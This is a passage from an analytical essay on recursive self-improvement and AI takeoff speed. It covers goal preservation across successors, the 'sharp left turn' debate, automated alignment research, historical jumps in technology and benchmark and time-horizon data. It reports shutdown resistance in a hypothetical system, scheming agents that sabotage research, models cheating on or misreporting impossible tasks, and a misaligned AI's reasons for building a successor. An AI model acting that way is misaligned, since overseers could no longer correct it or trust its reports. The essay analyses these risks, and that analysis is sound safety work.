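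Logicians have found ways around this problem. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the work that raised it also included two endless chains of agents in which each agent could justify activating the next and none fell below a set level of reasoning power. The same paper suggests letting a successor think but not act. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that avoid the problem.

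The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that an agent that reasons with probabilities avoids the obstacle. Demski and colleagues used this to prove some positive results. In the simplest, an agent chooses its whole policy before it starts, deciding what it will do in every possible situation. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without the rewriting. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the two policies do equally well, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

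This result leaves out the hard part, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later self to do new thinking. Demski and colleagues also studied an agent that decides one step at a time, which can fail to coordinate even with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and will receive $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it believes that it probably presses red the other time, it will press red this time too and end up with $5 instead of $10. Their first proof that this agent would not want to modify itself assumes that such failures don't happen, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches and say that the theory is a long way from giving practical advice.

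Today's AI systems are neural networks that act without waiting for proofs, so the obstacle's importance is open to question. In the discussion of *Seeking collaborators*, a call for help with this research, one participant thought the obstacle was important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but was more excited about designs in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed. The obstacle rules out only the certainty that a proof would give, and a system may still have good reason to expect its successor to work well.

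In real systems, an agent may not fully understand its own goals, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes. A neural network's goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and the network may not be able to either. A network building a successor with a different design couldn't simply copy its goals across. It would have to train them into the successor and judge the result from behavior, which is the same inner alignment problem its developers faced.

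### Goals stated in outdated concepts

A goal can lose its meaning even if a successor inherits it word for word. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. A machine built then to keep the aether undisturbed would have had nothing to protect once it learned relativity.

The old concept usually has several possible replacements rather than none. Byrnes imagines a designer who made people to spread their genes, then returns to find they have replaced their DNA with a synthetic molecule that resists cancer. Whether they have carried out her plan or ruined it depends on whether she cared about DNA itself or about any molecule that does its job. Nothing in the ancient world would have settled this, because DNA was the only such molecule there. Most everyday concepts survive new knowledge well enough. People kept drinking water, for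 example, after chemists worked out what it was. Trouble arises when two readings of a goal agree in every case the developers tested but disagree in cases only the successor will meet.

Developers could try to settle such questions as they come up, but only if they understood them. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares people who don't understand them to a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner and the park, but it can't understand the question about moving.

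### The sharp left turn

Soares's essay predicts what he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that a team will eventually build a system whose abilities carry over to fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time, and sums this up by saying that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

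His reason is that experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and fails at its tasks, so training on almost any task pushes it toward accurate thinking. Nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its developers intended. A system with the wrong goal can perform perfectly in training if the right goal would lead to the same behavior there.

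Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to follow objectives in plain English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one system begins to generalize much further. The habits that helped it think clearly keep working, but it stops reliably allowing shutdown because it now has reasons to survive and can act on them. This is worse than random drift because greater ability works against what the developers trained.

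Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but once they were capable enough, they invented contraception. He adds that a sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He admits that skeptics may stay skeptical until it is too late, because he wouldn't count an AI's skill at moral questions as evidence against his prediction, and he thinks most of the early warnings have already appeared. He could imagine changing his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn.

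Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that humans' rapid gain in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. On his estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope argued that AI developers do not discard learning on anything like that scale, so a new system could not make a similar leap by starting to retain it.

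Pope also rejects the comparison between human goals and AI goals. Pope argues that modern people grow up in and learn from modern surroundings, so they resemble a new model trained on different data more than ancient people moved to a new place. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of whether a single trained system would change its goals in a new situation.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism in the old case seldom applies exactly to the new one. That objection is fair against Pope's strongest claim, that nobody should cite evolution in this debate at all. Pope's explanation may also be incomplete, since one reader pointed out that farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups in a second jump, long after culture began. Still, one case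 with a fairly specific cause is weak evidence for a general law about intelligence.

Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. When developers change a model's design, they may have to retune their training on human feedback, but he expects ordinary engineering to be enough. He suggests that researchers pick pairs at random and test them. But most of the advances on his list make training cheaper or more stable, so they are weak evidence about a successor that thinks in a different way. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, which developers would need most if a system's behavior stopped being a good guide to its goals.

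Pope is also more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. He thinks a model's values come mostly from its data, and that such feedback loops could make those values less like human values. He considers this risk manageable.

Another critic, Beren Millidge, reverses Soares's slogan and argues that alignment generalizes further than capability. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a devastating plague can still be firmly against making one. Similarly, an AI could learn human preferences about actions far beyond its present abilities.

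Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and he accepts that a robust motive to be helpful would guide a system through many new situations. But he doubts that the motive would stay robust in a system that keeps discovering new ideas and options by itself. He imagines a designer who gave people their brains and drives 100,000 years ago and then left them alone. If she returned today, she would find much the same brains, but also ice cream, video games and hardly anyone offering their life savings to become a sperm donor. AI developers can supervise their systems far more closely than she did, but only while they understand what the systems are doing.

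### Whether errors fade or build up

These arguments concern how a single large change affects goals. Recursive self-improvement could involve many changes in a row, so even small errors might matter. The numbers in both illustrations below are invented.

If each generation of a self-improving AI has a 0.99 probability of keeping the previous generation's goals, the original goals survive fifty generations with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If the probability per generation is 0.999, the result is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that each generation either keeps the goals or loses them, that the handovers are independent, and that lost goals never come back.

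In a second illustration, goals shift gradually, with each generation adding one unit of error. If each generation also corrects 20 percent of the error it inherits, total error levels off at 5 units, because at that level the correction removes one unit. If each generation instead amplifies inherited error by 10 percent, total error passes 57 units after twenty generations.

| What happens to inherited error | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
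|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent corrected | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Passed on unchanged | 3.0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Amplified by 10 percent | 3.3 | 16 | 57 | 1,164 |

The dispute is over which case applies. Pope expects engineers to notice and repair most problems, as in the top row. Soares's shutdown example belongs in the bottom row, since a system that slightly resists correction has a reason to make its successor resist more. The three cases differ very little after three generations, so a good early record would not show developers which case they were in. A total error of 5 is reassuring only if a system with that much error is still safe.

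A system that faithfully preserves its goals through self-improvement also preserves the errors it inherited, because they aren't errors by the standard of those goals. Correcting them requires a standard outside the system, such as people who can still recognize what they originally meant, or a goal that includes deferring to those people.

Evidence from current systems supports this. Chen and colleagues report that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation by nine models, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. If an AI system reviewed its successor's goals in the same way, it might make them sound better without bringing them closer to what people intended.

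### Having AI do the alignment research

People can provide outside feedback for today's models, but they may not be able to for systems far more capable than themselves. The main proposed answer is to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one version of the plan to automate alignment research. Researchers begin with an AI agent that can run experiments, and confirm that it is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agent helps them align a slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that the new one is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the work of aligning the next one, and people hand over more of the research at each stage.

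The plan resembles the step-by-step approach MacAskill described. It is also appealing because the supply of alignment research would grow as the problem got harder. Some early evidence suggests that AI can do part of this work, although *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the first agent is honest. The agents might produce a convincing safety assessment that contains errors nobody notices. People can check whether the code for an experiment runs, but they have to use judgment to decide what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one, and human judgment on such questions may be wrong in systematic ways.

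Training could make these errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, revealing to the model that it is being tested. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time.

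An assessment can also go wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If reviewers start with even odds that the agent is scheming, and each result is twice as likely from an honest agent as from a scheming one, ten independent papers lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. If the papers overlap so completely that they amount to one, the probability falls only to 33 percent. AI researchers with the same weights and training data would probably share more hidden assumptions than human scientists would.

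Most sciences eventually recover from such mistakes, as physics did from the aether, because later experiments expose them. In alignment, researchers could discover the mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

This objection is strongest for the late stages of the plan, because an early agent might still be too weak to do irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something plainly deceptive. But a false result that people accept early could become an assumption in all later research.

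They treat these as open research problems and do not conclude that the plan is hopeless. In one experiment they propose, one team directs an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would roughly measure the share of errors that reviewers correct, which the second illustration assumed to be 20 percent.

Byrnes accepts that AI tools could make human alignment researchers perhaps 50 percent more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain, or complete replacement, would require the kind of independent, open-ended learning that makes AI dangerous. If so, people would have to align such a system before it could help them with alignment. This is a version of the case for a narrow window, and like that case it does not rule out smaller, earlier contributions.

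Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If AI systems do all the later work, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work that people do. Once they start it and take no further part, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. He would welcome some help from AI and thinks an automated process is better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

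Conitzer doubts people could do this last piece of work well, because they do not agree on what they are preparing for. At a workshop in October 2026, his group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining fundamentally different outcomes.

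Keeping people involved would avoid a single final handover, and Conitzer considers their involvement essential to good judgment. He points out that leading models have failed in several new ways over the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw these failures. But he doubts that human approval would mean much when the people giving it are far less capable than the system. A judge deciding on bail may already find it hard to overrule a fairly simple program that labels someone "high-risk".

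His argument moves the first-try requirement to an earlier, less capable system, where it may be easier to meet. The last human contribution would not have to be perfect if the automated researcher corrected the errors people had left. If the researcher amplified those errors instead, even very careful human work would eventually fail.

### Whether a misaligned system would build its successor

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the first agent is secretly misaligned. Such an agent might sabotage the research, but it would also face an alignment problem, since a more capable successor might not share its goals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* models a machine that activates another only if it can trust the new machine to achieve the first machine's goal. A misaligned AI that followed this rule might refuse to build anything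 it couldn't align. The feedback loop in premise 3 would then stall at the first system with its own goals and enough foresight to protect them.

This is a good reason to doubt that a misaligned system would rush into a completely new design. It's a weaker reason to expect such a system to stop gaining power, because the system could run more copies of itself, buy faster chips or write better tools without changing its goals. It might also underestimate how hard alignment is and build a successor it wrongly believed to be loyal.

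A system that understood the risk of building a disloyal successor might still accept it. Suppose the system expects to achieve 10 percent of what it wants if it stays as it is, perhaps because its developers will soon replace it. Suppose also that a loyal successor would achieve everything the system wants and a disloyal one nothing. By the system's own standards, building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of loyalty is above 10 percent.

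Competition could have the same effect. Conitzer reports that some people at the workshop described self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country does better by going ahead, but all would be better off if none did. Others disputed this description. Rival AI systems could be in the same position, each unsure of its own successor but more worried about a rival's.

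## Historical records of sudden progress

Premise 1 would be easier to believe if technologies often progressed far faster than their past trends predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) collects cases in which they did. The same research group measured how long computers took to go from beginner level to matching the best humans at chess, Go and other tasks. Both projects predate today's large language models, and AI has since improved on some difficult tests much faster than the tasks they studied would suggest.

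### Ten large jumps

The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have improved suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people. For each one, they gathered historical figures for a measurable quantity, such as the height of the tallest building. They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention raises it to 800 today, it has gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Since the gain took only five years, the researchers would count a jump of 95 years.

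A study of 38 historical trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only 14 were both large, meaning at least 100 years of progress, and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly fell outside it. Ten events produced those 14 jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
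| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
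| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends AI Impacts examined contained a large, robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. Even in these trends, they accounted for only 14 percent of progress on average.

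Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. The 16 single-feature trends had 73 jumps, 32 of them large, while the six job-performance trends had two, neither of them large. One determined person can push a single feature very far, as the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel did when he built the Great Eastern about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. If general capability in AI is more like doing a job well than like size, the study is mild evidence against a large jump, although it included only six job-performance trends.

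Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. At the 15 index points a year from the earlier examples, a ten-year jump in AI would require 150 points at once, more than nine times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, did not qualify. It won a 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for the best entry two years earlier, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). So the study of past jumps gives some reason to doubt that AI will make a century of progress at once, but it has almost no bearing on MacAskill's guess of three to five years of progress in one year. It also includes no technology that did the research for its own next version.

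### Thresholds behind the jumps

Several of the jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because airplanes could finally fly far enough, not because they suddenly became faster. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early airplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Airplanes kept getting faster for sixteen years before they had the range to cross, so the record then reflected all of that extra speed at once.

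The ballistic missile had even less room for a gradual start. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is traveling at about 7,000 knots when its engines stop. Someone watching rocket speeds rise could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

These cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that smooth progress can have abrupt results. An AI system might improve for years at programming, persuasion and planning while being unable to stay on course for more than a few hours, then become far more capable in practice once it could stay on course for longer. The same cases give some hope of warning, since the range of airplanes and the speed of rockets could be measured in advance. AI developers can track many such quantities, but they don't know which one will matter in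 the way that range did for airplanes.

The choice of measure can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Nuclear weapons are one of the most extreme cases. Over about a thousand years, chemists improved explosives from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, a threshold in the chain reaction, very heavy spending, and scientists understanding the possibility only after it was already worth a huge effort. Anyone who models AI on nuclear physics, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, is therefore starting from a technology that advanced exceptionally abruptly.

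Some jumps marked the start of a faster trend. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A lasting change of pace would matter more for premise 1 than an isolated leap. But a trend that speeds up can also stop. British warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, the same shape that the growth models produce when r is above 1. Grace's figures end around then, but she has the impression that little happened for a while, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

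### Many small innovations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. If he was right, no single insight matters very much, so most records should show fairly smooth progress, and one team should rarely be able to get far ahead of everyone else.

Much of the historical record shows no sudden jumps. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and found none in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It also found none from 1840 to 2015 in the capacity of telecommunications links, measured by how much they carried and how far, although engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fiber. Penicillin did not produce such a jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis.

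Smooth curves don't prove that many small insights caused them. Steady growth in spending could produce the same curve, and so could a few deep ideas that take years to spread through an industry. Some exceptions to smooth progress also count against Hanson. The Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, put one country far ahead of the rest in explosives. Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, may have made fast transatlantic communication possible years earlier. But neither project gave anyone a general lead in technology. Hanson's UberTool would have needed a lead across most industries, and AI Impacts' collection contains nothing like that.

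Even if Hanson is right about where innovations come from, their effects may be sudden. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site notes that researchers can plot graphs on which the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, was not a big improvement over competing designs, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI nevertheless became much more useful. Hanson's view is therefore a better argument against one company getting far ahead of the rest of the world than against the whole field crossing a threshold together.

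### From beginner to the best human

Yudkowsky predicts that AI will pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, because he thinks the distance between them is tiny on a scale that also includes mice. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* tests this idea against cases in which machines had already crossed that distance. The table gives dates from the group's later, more detailed pages.

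| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Labeling images (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of the end points are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because he was ill. In the strategy video game StarCraft, the program AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018. Korzekwa (2020) takes this as evidence that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, not that it was better than every human.

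Chess has the best records. Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest a human has achieved. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at about 800 in 1957, though the book that gives this rating cites no source for it. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, an average gain of 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year since Rybka. Chess programs therefore improved at about the same average rate before and after they passed the best humans. At 43 points a year, going from a typical professional rating of 2,200 to the human record would take about 16 years.

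Chess is therefore a poor precedent for the quick passage through the top human level that MIRI expects, but Go is a better one. Although Go programs took thirty years to cross the human range, they improved quickly at the end. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Chess programs would take more than eight years to gain that much at their average pace.

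Progress in image labeling was fast throughout the human range, but that range may be too narrow. AI Impacts set the lower end by asking five people to try the task, and the upper end by one trained person's error rate of 5.1 percent. Nobody makes a career of labeling ImageNet pictures, so the best possible human might do much better. Progress can also be slow just below expert level, as it was with medical images. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, describes software for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes that was only slightly below expert level in 1996 and matched the experts in 2016. Johnson describes this as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart.

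Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found the data convincing and asked how to reconcile them with the intuitive appeal of Yudkowsky's argument. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make some brains work less well than others of nearly the same design. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but adding a random part won't necessarily improve it. Nearly identical brains can therefore perform very differently, and an engineer can't infer from their similarity how hard it would be to close the gap in performance.

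The sample is small and comes mostly from games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by this research, found that for some tasks people test programs only against experts, so the date when programs entered the range of human performance is unknown. AI Impacts also warns that past times for crossing that range are less informative if AI begins to improve itself. Those times come from programs that people improved by hand over decades, usually for one game at a time.

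### Two recent benchmarks

Since 2020, general-purpose models have quickly reached high scores on tests that their designers expected to be very hard. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score rose from about 5 percent at the test's launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

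The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven more. Before that, a right answer to any of those 19 problems might have been marked wrong, so part of the final rise may come from the changes, but they can't account for most of the rise from 5 percent. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and the last score of 97.6 percent matches 40 right answers on the other 41.

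OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones that Epoch AI had kept back, which makes OpenAI's access less of a concern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems with numerical shortcuts that the mathematician who wrote them had not intended, so those correct answers were less impressive than they looked.

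ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A revision in April raised the best launch score to 0.50 percent. The record then rose to 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and to 30.2 percent with Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard harness. The harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and it is the same for every company's model.

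The scoring rule exaggerates some of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for a level is calculated by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent, so a tenfold gain in efficiency can look like a hundredfold gain in ability. The rule may have mattered less in practice. ARC Prize had expected AI models to solve games inefficiently at first, but found that once a strong model has inferred a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

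With a harness that lets Astra keep its private reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories, its best score rose to 99.9 percent. At the low setting for reasoning effort, the same change raised its score from 17.5 to 98 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are a small example of the kind of missing piece that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind when they mentioned long-term memory, and in this case changing settings was enough to supply it.

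These fast rises don't mean that AI crossed the human range in general ability within months. Designers choose problems just beyond the reach of current models, so a new benchmark usually covers a narrow range of ability that models are about to reach. Chess ratings, by contrast, run from beginners to well beyond the world champion. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, but the comparison group was about 500 members of the public whom the designers did not choose for skill at puzzles, so the result can't show how Astra compares with the best players. FrontierMath Tier 4 starts far above what most people can do and covers only mathematics.

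Companies can also train for a type of test without making a model better at much else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

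Even in mathematics, a full score on Tier 4 left plenty of room for improvement. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and Astra solved two of them (3 percent). This doesn't put Astra below human mathematicians, since none of them had solved these problems either. Unsolved problems can measure ability beyond the human range, which Tier 4 could no longer do.

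The recent results make it unsafe to forecast from the older crossing times. Chess programs needed decades of work on chess alone, whereas one general-purpose model reached the top of both new benchmarks. The 14 months for Tier 4 are not comparable to the 49 years for chess, but scores seem unlikely to have risen so fast if general-purpose models improved at the pace of the old game-playing programs.

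### Humans and chimpanzees

The oldest example in the argument is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares read it as evidence of a threshold in intelligence, because the brains of human ancestors grew gradually. They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that were useless for building rockets until all of them were good enough.

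They add that AI can very quickly grow by a factor of three or four, the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a factor of 1,200, or five or six such increases in a row. If size alone mattered, AI would already have had several chances to cross such a threshold. It improved enormously over those steps, but it did not surpass humans the way humans surpassed chimpanzees. Parameters and brain tissue are too different for the comparison to prove much in either direction.

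Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science. Large improvements in those abilities were therefore still easy to make, and they came quickly once the abilities began to matter for survival. AI developers try to make each system useful, so he expects them to make such improvements as they go. On this account, the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened quickly because evolution began selecting for different abilities, which gives little reason to expect a jump in AI while developers keep aiming for usefulness.

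The Paris Gun is a close parallel. It fired shells about 25 miles up, while the previous known record was about one mile. The record jumped because someone began to pursue a goal that required altitude. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. It was inaccurate and carried little explosive, and the German army built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

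Christiano's reply is persuasive for abilities that developers already measure and sell, but weaker for others. Companies train models on tasks they can score, and the ability to carry out a plan against opposition for months is hard to score. If developers have neglected such an ability, and they or an AI system improving its own successor then start to train for it, it could improve as suddenly as human technology did.

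## Measurements of how fast AI is advancing

A benchmark that AI models master within two years can't measure their progress over ten. Comparing models over longer periods requires a scale on which both early and recent models get meaningful scores. METR built such a scale based on how long each task takes a skilled person and whether an AI agent can finish it.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve relating the agent's success to the human time, and read off the length at which the curve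 crosses 50 percent. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, an agent succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no background in the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The tasks come mostly from software engineering,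 machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the answers.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The earliest version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about three to twelve hours. The estimated pace of growth in time horizons depends on the starting year.

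| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Horizons have grown faster in recent years, but the last figure is sensitive to how it is measured. The doubling time was 109 days on METR's old set of tasks, so almost the same models seemed to improve considerably faster once METR changed the tasks. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. A chart by Dror Poleg that uses a later results file gives doubling times of 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

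METR compared an exponential curve with other curves, including the hyperbola that the growth models produce when r is above 1, using data on AI models released up to March 2025. The exponential fit the data much better. This is evidence against runaway progress up to early 2025, before AI agents did much of the work at AI companies.

### Beyond sixteen hours

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then got a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The horizon is the task length at which a model would fail half the time. When a model passes almost everything, that length lies near or past the end of the data, so a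 few tasks determine the estimate. The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. It now labels every value above 16 hours as unreliable.

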